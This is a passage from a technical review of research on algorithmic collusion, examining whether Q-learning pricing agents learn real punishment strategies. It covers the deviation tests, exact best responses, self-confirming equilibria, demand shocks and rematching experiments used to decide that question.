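| Share of states leading to the largest attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned exactly to the earlier price | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Periods until the return, on average | 5.14 | 14.08 |
| Returns that ended well above the competitive price | 94.2% | 68.2% |

"Well above" here means more than 30 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

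Seventy per cent is roughly what probability theory predicts for agents that have learned nothing. If each of 225 states leads to a randomly chosen next state, the map has about 3.3 attractors on average, and most states usually lead to one of them. Two states picked at random lead to the same attractor about two times in three. Many random trials also end at high prices because the fifteen available prices average 1.70, about halfway between the competitive and the monopoly price. A random table therefore sets fairly high prices without any learning.

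Training made the return nearly certain, faster, and more likely to end at a high price. Part of the gain in speed probably comes from how the researchers measured it. A random map tends to settle into cycles of about nine states, and a pair in a long cycle needs several periods to return to a particular price. Most trained pairs end at constant prices, so they don't have this delay.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the effect of training as "speed and placement". Training also made the rival's price drop much more regular. Suppose a pair has settled at 1.78 and every other row of its tables contains a random price. Nine of the fifteen prices are lower than 1.78, so the rival would lower its price after about 60 per cent of deviations. Trained rivals lowered their prices in 99 per cent of pairs after a cut and in 94 per cent after a rise. Chance therefore can't explain how regular the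 drops were, although it can explain most of the returns.

So the low off-path prices come from training. It is still unclear whether the agents learned them as a response to deviations, or learned them earlier, while both were still pricing competitively, and never replaced them.

### What the rest of the table looks like

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined the agents' policies directly. They fixed each agent's own last price at its long-run level and recorded how its next price varied with the rival's last price. They then calculated the rank correlation between these responses and the prices that would earn the most in a single period, which rise smoothly with the rival's price. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. Across 2,048 agents, it averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. Plots of the full policies showed high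 and low prices scattered over the whole grid, with no visible structure.

The researchers take this as evidence that the off-path policy can't support a credible threat. But a punishment strategy isn't supposed to follow the single-period curve. An agent with a perfect grim trigger at 1.78 would answer a rival's 1.78 with 1.78, and any of the other fourteen prices with the competitive price. Its rank correlation with the curve would be about 0.12, lower than the trained agents' average. A correlation close to 1 would suggest that an agent simply maximises its current-period profit instead of punishing deviations.

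A rank correlation also exaggerates disorder when the ranked values are close together. If an agent responds to every price cut with roughly the same low price, as rivals did on average in the 2020 experiment, the ranking of its responses means very little.

The scattered prices are harder to dismiss. Calvano and colleagues also noticed them, writing that the severity of punishment varies "rather capriciously" with the distance from the long-run prices. When they averaged policies over sessions that had settled on the same prices, they found a spike at those prices and no recognisable pattern elsewhere. An agent that had worked out the best move in each state would presumably show more order, since neighbouring states present almost the same problem. But even a poorly calibrated punishment can deter a price cut if it costs the cheater more than the cut earns.

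A table with 225 rows is detailed enough to hold a proper punishment strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such strategies by hand into tables of that size. Under the first, the agent charges the competitive price whenever its rival's last price was below a threshold, and the cooperative price otherwise. The second has the same trigger, but once the agent's own last price is competitive, it keeps charging that price. The researchers simulated a rival that undercut for five periods and then returned to the cooperative price. The agent punished for exactly five periods under the first strategy before returning to the cooperative price, and punished forever under the second. Both strategies form clean bands when plotted on the price grid.

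The hand-built rules show that the table's format didn't prevent the agents from learning a punishment strategy. They don't show that Q-learning could have found these particular rules, or that every effective punishment would be as simple.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the disorder to a lack of off-path experience. If they are right, a finer price grid should weaken coordination, because the same number of periods has to cover more states. They kept training at two million periods and measured where average prices lay between the competitive level (0) and the monopoly level (1). The average fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. On the two finest grids, nearly all pairs ended at the same price.

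The agents ended at a value of 0.24, which corresponds to a price of about 1.58. This is also the best price against a rival that prices at random. With 100 prices the table has a million entries, so two million periods allow only two updates per entry on average, and these agents had probably learned little more than how to respond to an exploring rival. Calvano and colleagues, who trained until the policies stopped changing, still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices, whereas a constant price of 1.58 would give about 37 per cent. The results on the finer grids therefore show what happens when agents have little experience. With 15 prices, two million periods allow almost 600 updates per entry on average, although the agents spread them very unevenly.

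### Can a single attractor and a punishment coexist?

Calvano and colleagues argued that overshooting, the further fall in prices after a small forced cut, would be hard to explain as a mechanical return to rest. The argument works for a smooth system, where a small disturbance causes a small movement. A Q-learning table isn't smooth, because training sets each row separately and neighbouring states can lead to entirely different prices. Prices will overshoot if the table sets low prices in the states next to the long-run state and then leads back up. A map with a single attractor can therefore easily overshoot, whatever the reason for the low prices.

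The same kind of map can also contain a real punishment. *Learning to Charge More* describes one in which firms raise their prices step by step to the collusive level and return to the competitive price whenever one firm deviates. On the grid of Calvano and colleagues, the agents could stay at 1.78 if both charged it, go up one step if both charged the same lower price, and drop to 1.47 in every other case.

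Two agents with this rule end at 1.78 from any of the 225 states, and they react to a price rise exactly as they do to a cut. After a cut of a single step, to 1.74, both fall further, to 1.47. The rule also deters cheating, because an agent that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62 gains about 0.03 in that period but loses about 0.10 in the next, and its profit stays reduced for several more periods. This pair would show the single attractor and the undirected response that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, even though each agent has a punishment strategy.

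In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only four states, we can likewise use the number of attractors to tell whether a pair forgives, but not whether it punishes. A pair that always cooperates has one attractor, and so does a Pavlov pair, although only the Pavlov players respond to a defection. A grim-trigger pair, which makes the harshest threat, has two.

The return is therefore uninformative when a pair has a global attractor, though the agents may still be using punishment. In the minority of pairs with several attractors, the return can be informative because play could have settled elsewhere.

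The drop in the rival's price is more informative, but it can also mislead. den Boer and colleagues constructed an example with a high price (C) and a low price (D). Both agents play C unless agent 1 alone defected to D in the previous round, in which case both play D. If a researcher forces agent 1 to defect, both agents therefore defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. At the payoffs of the pricing game, the deviation loses money for any discount factor above 0.27. This response has every element of the familiar pattern, but the two strategies are not in equilibrium. Agent 1 never reacts when agent 2 defects, so agent 2 could undercut it forever and lose nothing.

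In this example, only agent 1 lacks a punishment strategy. Agent 2 does punish agent 1, and at a discount factor of 0.95 agent 1 can do no better than cooperate. But if the researcher forced agent 2 to defect, both agents would cooperate again in the next round. A test that forces only agent 1 to defect would miss this, which is a good reason to force a deviation on each agent in turn.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measure how much a rival cuts its price for each unit the deviator cuts. In this game, even an agent that only maximises its current profit cuts by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit. Trained Q-learning agents cut by 1.3 per unit, and the deviator lost money. Tran and Yu call a response enforcement, "whatever rule produces it", if it exceeds the current-profit baseline and the deviation is unprofitable.

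That definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether undercutting is safe. But it would also count low prices left over from an earlier, competitive stage of training as enforcement, so it leaves open whether the agents learned the response as a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's stricter standard requires the rule to respond to departures from a particular path and to keep play on that path by making departures unprofitable.

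### High prices without any threat

Agents can charge high prices without reaching an equilibrium that punishes deviations. den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of their two-price game, which is small enough to check every pair of policies for equilibrium. About 41 per cent ended with two Pavlov players and 2 per cent with two grim-trigger players, the only equilibria with a punishment. Both agents charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. Even if the Pavlov and grim-trigger pairs always charged it, some 30 percentage points must have come from pairs that were not in equilibrium. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in 2026, the researchers accept that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but only on timescales too long to matter to a firm.

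Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a mechanism they call spontaneous coupling, which can sustain cooperation among agents with no memory. In their example, Alice and Bob each have two dollars and can invest them in a shared pool or keep them. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the two split it equally. With *g* = 1.8, each gets 3.60 if both invest and 2.00 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.80 and the other gets 3.80. Each earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which investing means cooperating.

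Each player uses a Q-learning algorithm with two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Neither player can retaliate, because neither has a memory of the last round. The algorithm picks a random move 10 per cent of the time.

Suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate. Alice's algorithm occasionally defects at random and earns 3.80, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. Alice then defects regularly. Bob's cooperation now earns only 1.80, so his estimate for it falls and he soon defects too. Both now earn about 2.00, and because they defect in nearly every round, their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for cooperating stay close to the level they had when both cooperated. Soon, at almost the same time, both have a higher estimate for cooperating than for defecting, and the cycle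 starts over.

The cycle occurs because each algorithm makes the error of comparing an up-to-date estimate with an old one. The algorithms explore independently, but they make this error together because each one's payoffs depend on what the other is doing. Neither algorithm's move depends on what the other did, so the short spells of mutual defection are not punishment, though an observer might mistake them for it.

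Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this can happen only if the exploration rate is low enough. For algorithms that start with identical estimates, the limit is 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*). With *g* = 1.8 the limit is two-thirds, well above an exploration rate of 10 per cent. With *g* = 1.1 it is just under 10 per cent, so the same algorithms end in mutual defection. Below the limit, the outcome depends on the initial estimates. If these lead to the cooperative outcome, the formula for *g* = 1.8 implies that both algorithms prefer cooperating about 99 per cent of the time.

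Coupling disappears if the algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed, as it does when it learns after each round what the other move would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that coupling can sustain high prices in the pricing market studied by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, where the agents had no memory either.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found another way the same result can arise. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, they studied sellers whose algorithms run price experiments and ignore competitors' prices. Prices could rise as far as the monopoly level when the experiments gave clear results, but stayed competitive when the results were noisy. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, however, algorithms that ignore competitors' prices can still learn to punish themselves. For instance, an agent that remembers its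 own last price could keep its price low for a while after cutting it, which would make its deviation costly.

Tran and Yu found a case without retaliation in a trading game. A few traders privately know what an asset is worth, and the more each one trades, the more the price moves against all of them. They earn the most together if all hold back, but each can gain by trading more. Patient Q-learning agents held back, going 86 per cent of the way from competitive trading to the cartel level. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more, the other did not react, and the deviation was profitable. Agents that cared only about the current period held back even more. The agents held back because random noise in the price sometimes made a large order look like a mistake, so the agent abandoned it and never corrected its estimate. With much less noise, the other trader did react, but too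 weakly to make the deviation unprofitable.

These mechanisms can produce high prices or restrained trading without a threat, but it is less clear how much they explain in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues. Spontaneous coupling, as Banchio and Mantegazza model it, can't produce the price war after a forced deviation, because a frozen agent without memory makes the same move whatever happens. The discount factor also cancels out of their formulas, so patience should not affect how much the agents cooperate. But in the pricing game, the agents' profits fell sharply when they had less patience or no memory.

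Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, nevertheless argues that a similar process explains both the high prices and the apparent punishments in that game, and that neither causes the other. Agents first learn what each price is worth while their rivals are also experimenting. Those early estimates persist, and when all agents reduce their exploration together, they may never discover that undercutting would be profitable. Lambin supports this by showing that the game produces prices above the competitive level even when agents have no memory. Calvano and colleagues had found this too, but they considered the effect small, and much of it came from the spacing of the available prices. To cover the main experiment, Lambin's account still has to explain why adding memory raises the profit gain from 18.5 to 85 per cent if the agents don't use that memory to deter each other.

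## Whether deviating pays, and which deviations to test

Lambin suspects that undercutting would be profitable, while Calvano and colleagues think it would lose money. Once the policies are frozen, anyone who has both tables can calculate what a deviation would earn. The result depends heavily on what the deviating agent does after its first price cut.

A visible response from the rival doesn't settle the question, because it may cost the deviator less than the deviation earned. Let dₜ be the deviator's payoff *t* periods after the deviation begins, and pₜ the payoff it would have received in that period if play had continued undisturbed. The discounted gain from deviating is

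gain = (d₀ − p₀) + δ(d₁ − p₁) + δ²(d₂ − p₂) + …

The response deters the deviation only if this sum is negative. In their audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated it for the usual forced price cut. The cut earned the deviator 0.035 in the first period and cost it 0.208 afterwards, a net loss of 0.173, or about half of one period's profit. It lost money in 946 pairs (92 per cent). In the other 78, the rival responded too mildly, so the cut was profitable even though a plot of prices would have shown retaliation.

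The formula doesn't say what the deviator does after the first period. Researchers have filled this gap in three ways:

- The standard one-period test, which produced the figures above, lets the agent's own policy choose every later move.
- Q-loss, a measure that Calvano and colleagues use, compares the agent's move in a given state with the best move available there and gives the forgone payoff as a percentage. On-path Q-loss covers only the states that arise in undisturbed play.
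- An exact best response lets the deviator choose all its later moves as well. The researcher holds the partner's policy fixed and finds the most profitable plan by dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

### Grim trigger against tit-for-tat

The standard test can indicate that deviation is deterred even when a better deviation plan would pay. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the discount factor lowered to 0.6, one agent plays grim trigger and its partner plays tit-for-tat. They cooperate in every round, and the question is whether the grim-trigger agent would gain by deviating.

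| Plan for the grim-trigger agent | Payoffs, round by round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 7.5 |
| Defect once, then follow grim trigger | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 6.5 |
| Defect once, then cooperate for good | 5, 0, 3, 3, … | 7.7 |
| Alternate defection and cooperation | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 7.8 |

The standard test compares the first two rows, where defecting lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Forcing the tit-for-tat agent to defect would also lower its payoff, to 5.9. Both agents therefore pass the test, yet the grim-trigger agent could earn more than 7.5 by alternating.

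The test misses this because the agent's own rule causes most of its loss. Tit-for-tat would forgive the agent as soon as it cooperated again, but an agent playing grim trigger never does. Something similar may happen in the pricing game, where the algorithm that was forced to cut its price often keeps it low after regaining control. Calvano and colleagues write that it is tempting to say the deviating algorithm takes part in its own punishment.

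Dynamic programming finds the better plan. Against tit-for-tat, all that matters is what the partner is about to do. Let V(C) be the most the agent can earn from now on if the partner is about to cooperate, and V(D) the most it can earn if the partner is about to defect:

V(C) = the larger of 3 + 0.6 × V(C) and 5 + 0.6 × V(D)

V(D) = the larger of 0 + 0.6 × V(C) and 1 + 0.6 × V(D)

In each line, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. A computer can start from any guess and apply both lines repeatedly until the values stop changing, at about 7.81 and 4.69. At those values, the best plan is to defect when the partner is about to cooperate and cooperate when the partner is about to defect, which means alternating between the two. The method is the same in the pricing game, with 225 values and fifteen options for each.

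The agent's on-path Q-loss is zero if grim trigger resumes after the changed move, because CC is the only on-path state and the only alternative there is the defection that earns 6.5. The mistake is in the off-path state DC, where the agent has just defected. Grim trigger defects again and earns 2.5 from then on, whereas cooperating once and then resuming grim trigger would earn 3.9. If no single changed move pays in any state, a plan that changes several moves can't pay either, but checking only the on-path states isn't enough to establish that.

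In this game, the alternating plan is profitable and the single defection is not only when the discount factor is between 1/2 and 2/3. Below that range both deviations are profitable, and above it neither is.

### Half in equilibrium, or almost none

Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their sessions both agents were playing a best response on the path, which would make the pair a Nash equilibrium. The average on-path Q-loss was 0.2 per cent. In many of the other sessions, the agents missed a best response only because the best price lay between two steps of the grid and they had settled on the wrong step. Calvano and colleagues conclude that there is very little scope for exploiting a trained agent, "no matter how smart the opponent is".

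The pairs in equilibrium had an average profit gain of 0.854, compared with 0.849 for all sessions, so pairs that failed the check were about as profitable as pairs that passed it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use exact best responses and reach a very different result. An agent that switched to its best plan against its frozen partner would raise its discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The median gain was 16.2 per cent and the largest was 93.7 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

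They argue that the two sets of figures are compatible because they read Q-loss as changing one on-path move and then letting the agent's own policy resume. The 2020 paper's description is ambiguous: Calvano and colleagues speak of best responses but also say they solved a system of linear equations. That fits the audit's reading, because the equations are linear only if the agent's later moves are fixed in advance. If Calvano and colleagues did compute full best responses, the difference between half of all sessions and one pair in 1,024 would need another explanation.

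The sizes of the gains are also consistent with the audit's reading. With a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement repeated in every period counts twenty times over, so a plan needs to improve on the agent's own policy by only about 0.9 per cent of the discounted total at each step to gain 17.5 per cent overall. In on-path states the available improvement is 0.2 per cent per step, which adds up to only 4 per cent. But the average Q-loss over all 225 states was 1.8 per cent, so a plan that leaves the path could gain the full 17.5 per cent.

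Training explains part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the one-period cut lost money in all five, and the best response gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate how much of the gap longer training would close.

A typical agent earns about 0.32 per period, and the one-period cut adds 0.035. If the rival never reacted, undercutting it forever would raise profit by about 11 per cent. The average best response gains more than that, presumably because it steers the rival into states where the rival's table gives prices even higher than its usual one.

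If so, the test partly measures the scattered prices in the rest of the table. An agent could have learned a real response to price cuts and still have arbitrary prices in states it rarely visited, and an exact best response would exploit those prices. A large gain shows that the pair is not in equilibrium, but not that the agent never learned to respond to a price cut.

Dynamic programming requires the rival's whole table, which a real competitor may not have, but *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* shows that a learning agent can find profitable plans without it. When one algorithm was retrained against a colluding rival whose strategy was frozen, it learned strategies that were more profitable than its old one and more complex than a single undercut. Most, but not all, of these strategies were also more competitive than the old one.

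The paper proposes retraining as a test for collusion, since the agent changed its strategy only when the pair had been colluding. In the audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the same kind of exploitability as evidence for nearly the opposite conclusion, that nothing enforces the high prices. Both uses are possible, but retraining would fail to detect two agents that had really reached a collusive equilibrium, because neither could improve on its strategy.

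### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. But they may be wrong about what would happen otherwise, so a player may be missing a better strategy, which can't happen in a Nash equilibrium.

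Suppose the grim-trigger agent above believes that its partner also plays grim trigger. It then expects 7.5 from cooperating and at most 6.5 from defecting, so cooperating is its best choice given that belief. The partner actually plays tit-for-tat, and alternating would earn the agent more, but the agent can't learn this from what it observes because the partner cooperates in every round, as expected. For a Q-learning agent, the values in its Q-table play the role of beliefs.

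*Learning to Charge More* gives mathematical conditions under which Q-learning agents end up charging the high price in every state, without any punishment, and other conditions under which they end up with grim trigger. An observer of ordinary play couldn't tell these two outcomes apart.

The audit concludes that collusion survives "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay". This is too strong for single price cuts, at least under the original exploration schedule. A pair of agents that has settled after a million periods still encounters each possible cut hundreds of times before training ends. But a plan that requires two particular random prices in a row has only about a one-in-six chance of occurring even once in that time. The agents therefore get plenty of evidence about a single cut followed by their usual behaviour, but almost none about a cut followed by something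 new.

That pattern of experience would produce what the two studies found. Agents could learn that an ordinary price cut loses money, and remember this until training ends, without ever discovering the longer plans that would be profitable. The deterrence would then be learned but incomplete. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also call the deterrence incomplete, and they accept that retaliation may have a stabilising role against simple deviations.

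### Every pair of policies with two prices

With only two prices, researchers can check every pair of policies. Den Boer and colleagues checked all 256 pairs, using the competitive and monopoly prices. They required each policy to be a best response in every state, including off-path states, and allowed for the rival's random exploration.

This game has only three kinds of equilibrium: two agents that always defect, two grim-trigger agents and two Pavlov agents. Always defecting is an equilibrium at any exploration rate. At a discount factor of 0.95, grim trigger is an equilibrium only when each agent explores less than about 52 per cent of the time, and Pavlov only below about 29 per cent. In the simulations, exploration fell below the Pavlov threshold in period 12,308, and hardly any pairs played Pavlov before then.

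About 47 per cent of pairs ended in one of the three equilibria, a high pass rate for a test that covers every state. Calvano and colleagues, with 225 states instead of four, very rarely found pairs that passed such a test. This difference is consistent with the idea that agents learn good responses where they have enough experience, although the two games also differ in other ways.

In the two-price example from the previous section, where agent 1 never reacts to agent 2's defections, agent 2 would earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338 by defecting forever, a gain of 9 per cent. Forcing agent 2 to defect once would reveal that agent 1 does not react, but forcing either agent would not reveal the grim-trigger agent's profitable plan. Den Boer and colleagues recommend testing permanent price changes as well as one-period cuts. They also point out that a small Q-loss indicates at most that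 a pair is close to some equilibrium, which need not be collusive. For example, two agents that always defect have no Q-loss.

Nobody could enumerate the policy pairs in the fifteen-price game this way, because their number has 530 digits. Dynamic programming avoids the problem by checking only the pair that training produced. When the policies are neural networks, researchers can instead train a new agent to exploit the frozen partner, as some have done in trading games.

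Den Boer and colleagues conclude in the 2026 published version of their paper that competition authorities have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or program them to collude. Besides the slow learning, they object that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. They think this suggests that the firms would need an explicit agreement.

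Their other main argument is that a firm would do better with a different algorithm. Switching algorithms is another kind of deviation, made before training starts. The 2022 version tested Exp3, a standard method that ignores the rival's past prices and more often chooses prices that have done better so far. Den Boer and colleagues measured discounted profits from the first period on, using a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a firm facing a Q-learning rival earned 0.49 with Q-learning and 0.62 with Exp3, and the rival's profit fell from 0.49 to 0.26. At a discount factor of 0.95, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference.

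This is a good reason to doubt that firms would choose Q-learning, but it gives little evidence about whether trained agents deter deviations. The comparison at 0.9999 covers about 84,500 periods, and by the end the Q-learning agent still picks its price at random 71 per cent of the time, so Exp3 is mostly profiting from a rival that hasn't finished learning.

### When demand changes

A market with changing demand is a harder test, because the reward for cheating varies. A price cut earns more when demand is high, and the punishment may come when demand is low and there is less profit to lose.

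Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested whether deviating pays for two Q-learning agents selling identical products. Demand is high or low with equal probability each period, and both agents see it before setting prices. Because later demand is random, the same price cut can lead to many different price sequences. Ye therefore simulated each deviation a thousand times and compared the agent's average profit with what it would have earned without deviating.

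At a discount factor of 0.96, the most common outcome was a single price that both agents charged regardless of demand. Ye then forced one agent to undercut by the smallest possible step.

| | Cut made when demand is low | Cut made when demand is high |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deviations that paid | 17% | 31% |
| Deviator's profit compared with not deviating | 81% | 91% |

The cut was more tempting when demand was high, as expected, but it lost money on average at both demand levels. Larger cuts were profitable even less often. The 31 per cent share of profitable deviations is compatible with deterrence, because some of them were profitable only by luck. In one of Ye's sessions, a cut made in high demand was profitable only if demand then followed one of two sequences, with a combined probability of about 19 per cent.

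After a price cut, both agents kept prices low for several periods and then returned abruptly to the old price. Ye suggests that the gradual return seen in the original experiment is hard to learn when demand keeps changing.

At a discount factor of 0.76, the agents usually charged less when demand was high than when it was low (1.05 against 2.11 on average). Economic theory predicts this pattern for moderately patient firms, which lower their prices when demand is high to make cheating less tempting. But the agents' pricing failed the deviation test, since about 55 per cent of deviations were profitable. The agents often charged very low prices in ordinary play when demand was high. With one period of memory, they couldn't tell those prices from a punishment, so play soon returned to normal and the deviator faced little punishment.

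The pattern nevertheless survived training. Ye attributes this to play returning so quickly after random moves that the agents spent most of their time in the usual states and kept reinforcing them. The random deviations were also spread over many states, so each state received few of them. A pattern can therefore survive training even when a simple deviation from it is often profitable, so its survival isn't evidence of deterrence. Ye's test also returns control to the agent's own policy after the first cut, so the best available plan would do at least as well as the deviation tested.

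Demand shocks can also make punishment part of ordinary play. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning agents that can't be sure whether a low market price comes from a rival's cheating or from weak demand. The agents learned to respond to low prices with price wars that were harshest at first and then faded. Weak demand set off these wars even when nobody had deviated. Agents in such a market keep returning to the states in which they punish, so their responses there are less likely to be left over from early training than in a market where prices never move.

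## Whether the response belongs to the agent or to the pair

Nearly all the forced deviations described so far tested an agent with its training partner. Such a test can't show whether the agent has a strategy it would use against anyone or the two share a convention that works only between them. To find out, researchers use rematching, which pairs a trained agent with a partner from a different training run.

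Rematching takes agents off the path without any override. Suppose one agent settled at 1.78 with its partner and another settled at 1.70 with its own. If the two are matched and each charges its usual price, they reach a state that neither pair visited in undisturbed play. Each then chooses its next price from a row it rarely used late in training, and that choice often leads to another rarely used row.

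The first retaliatory price after a forced price cut is a property of the rival alone. The rival picks it from the row of its own table for the two prices just charged, so it would pick the same price if a different agent had made the cut. Later prices depend on both agents' tables, so the length of the price war, the recovery and the deviator's total loss are properties of the pair.

### Rematching while the agents keep learning

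Calvano and colleagues paired their trained agents with new partners, with exploration off but learning on. The average profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the researchers concluded that coordination is almost entirely specific to the pair. At first the agents kept trying prices that had worked with their old partners. They settled again in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a profit gain somewhat below the original level. Turning exploration back on restored that level.

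The quick recovery might mean that the agents brought something useful from their first partnership. But the agents explored for most of their original training time, so agents that don't explore might settle quickly regardless of what they had learned before.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, had independently trained Q-learning agents play each other for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if firms change prices every 15 minutes. The agents learned quickly, and the researchers rescaled their Q-tables so that the highest values matched the earnings from steady collusion. Agents that had colluded with their training partners reached about 70 per cent of the possible profit gain. Agents that started from random policies reached about 65 per cent, so most of the gain does not require a trained policy.

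### Rematching with learning off

To measure only what agents carry over from training, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off. They used the same kind of market, with 20 prices and several levels of production cost. Agents paired with their training partners reached 70 to 87 per cent of the possible profit gain, and a forced price cut led to the usual price war and recovery. Agents paired with strangers trained under identical conditions earned only about the competitive profit on average, even after playing on until they settled. When learning was switched back on, high profits largely returned, but slowly.

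Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 2,000 random matchings of their frozen agents. Their collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.669 between training partners to 0.134 between agents that had not trained together.

In the audit, the strangers' prices averaged close to the competitive level, but this doesn't mean that they had learned to compete. Some prices were at the bottom of the grid, others were scattered above it, and 7.4 per cent of matchings averaged less than the competitive price. Luo and colleagues also found that two independently trained agents could earn less than they would have at competitive prices.

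The strangers set lower prices than they would have if their tables were random. Random prices on this grid average 1.70, an index of about 0.5, whereas the strangers' index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53. Training must have left mostly low prices in the off-path rows. This result doesn't show whether those prices are a learned punishment or left over from early training.

The audit's index was just as low, at 0.138, when the strangers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The researchers averaged the index over all 225 starting states. Two strangers that start at 1.78 will stay there if each charges 1.78 whenever both did last time, but few of the other states can have led back to the old price. The researchers conclude that the high price carries over to a new partner but the pair's way of returning to it does not.

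Eschenbaum and colleagues examined two pairs of such strangers and report that neither could settle at the old price. This is hard to reconcile with fixed policies, for the reason just given. The old price may still have been a resting point that no other state led to.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced deviations on rematched pairs, but only after play had settled. By then the pairs were usually no longer charging a high price, and the deviation could not be distinguished from the other price movements. A more informative test would pair two agents that had settled on the same price with different partners, start them at that price, and force one of them to cut it.

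### A strategy that needs its partner

The audit argues that coordination would survive rematching if training had produced individual collusive strategies. This doesn't follow, because agents with real punishment strategies can also fail to coordinate with agents they didn't train with. The table shows the results of applying some simple rules to the fifteen-price game.

| Rules of the two strangers | Do they retaliate? | Where prices end up |
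|---|---|---|
| Both always charge 1.78 | No | 1.78 |
| Both play grim trigger at 1.78 and start there | Yes | 1.78 |
| Both play grim trigger at 1.78 and start anywhere else | Yes | 1.47 |
| One plays grim trigger at 1.78, the other at 1.74 | Yes | 1.47 |
| One climbs step by step to 1.78, the other to 1.74 | Yes | A cycle averaging 1.62 |

The last row uses the step-by-step rule described earlier, under which agents raise their prices while the prices match and drop to 1.47 when they don't. Two agents trained with different partners climb together to 1.74. One then stays there while the other moves up to 1.78, so both drop to 1.47. Their index averages about 0.32, about half what each would get with its own partner, although both punish price cuts. Only the agents that never retaliate keep their high price from every starting state.

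Agents in fully cooperative tasks have the same difficulty. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn in pairs to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Either convention works if both robots use it, but robots from different training runs crash half the time. Similarly, an agent that has learned a signalling code retains its learned responses to its partner's signals, even though it can't use the code with an agent it didn't train with.

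This is a good objection to the audit's inference, especially about recovery, because two agents have to agree on how to get back to high prices. It applies less to retaliation, since a low price hurts any rival. It also shows only that a real strategy could fail the test. Evidence that the trained agents have such a strategy has to come from tests within the pair.

Luo and colleagues offer more direct evidence that what some agents learn remains useful with a different opponent. They measured how well each agent did with its training partner and against an opponent that played the best response to it. Tit-for-tat does well on both measures, because a patient opponent does best by cooperating with it, while always-cooperate does well only with its training partner.

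Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 Q-learning policies, some of which kept prices high even against a best-responding opponent. Agents with these policies tended to do better with a new partner if they learned slowly and so kept more of their original policy. However, Luo and colleagues defined this group as the top third of their policies, so some of them may still be easy to exploit. In the trained pairs, they found no evidence of credible threats, which are punishments that would be rational to carry out.

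### Overfitting to a partner

Machine-learning researchers had measured the same kind of loss before economists did. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call it joint policy correlation. They trained several pairs that differed only in their random seed, then let every first player play with every second player. If D is the average reward of training partners and O that of strangers, the loss is

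loss = (D − O) / D

In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a light beam, the loss was 34, 63 and 72 per cent on three maps. It was under 3 per cent in two other games, where the agents collected apples or walked to a destination. Lanctot and colleagues think the loss was small in those two games because they didn't require coordination.

Most of the losses in pricing games are on a different scale, although they look similar. Economists usually subtract the competitive profit before measuring a gain, which makes the loss look larger. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the profit gain fell from 85 to 20 per cent, but the agents' actual profits fell by only about 23 per cent.

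A loss on this measure might come from adapting to one particular partner or from meeting any stranger. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tried to separate the two explanations. Some of their Q-learning agents kept the same partner throughout training, while others rotated among three. When they met strangers from another run, the agents with a permanent partner lost 0.28 on the profit-gain scale and the rotating agents lost 0.18. The difference is too uncertain to establish that a permanent partner makes the loss worse.

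So much of the loss may have little to do with having a single partner. But each rotating agent still met only three others, and the four may have developed their own convention.

Lanctot and colleagues added much more variety by training agents against mixtures of earlier policies, and the loss in laser tag fell to between 5.5 and 15 per cent. A similar experiment in a pricing game could show whether agents learn a punishment that works against many different partners.

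### Scripted opponents

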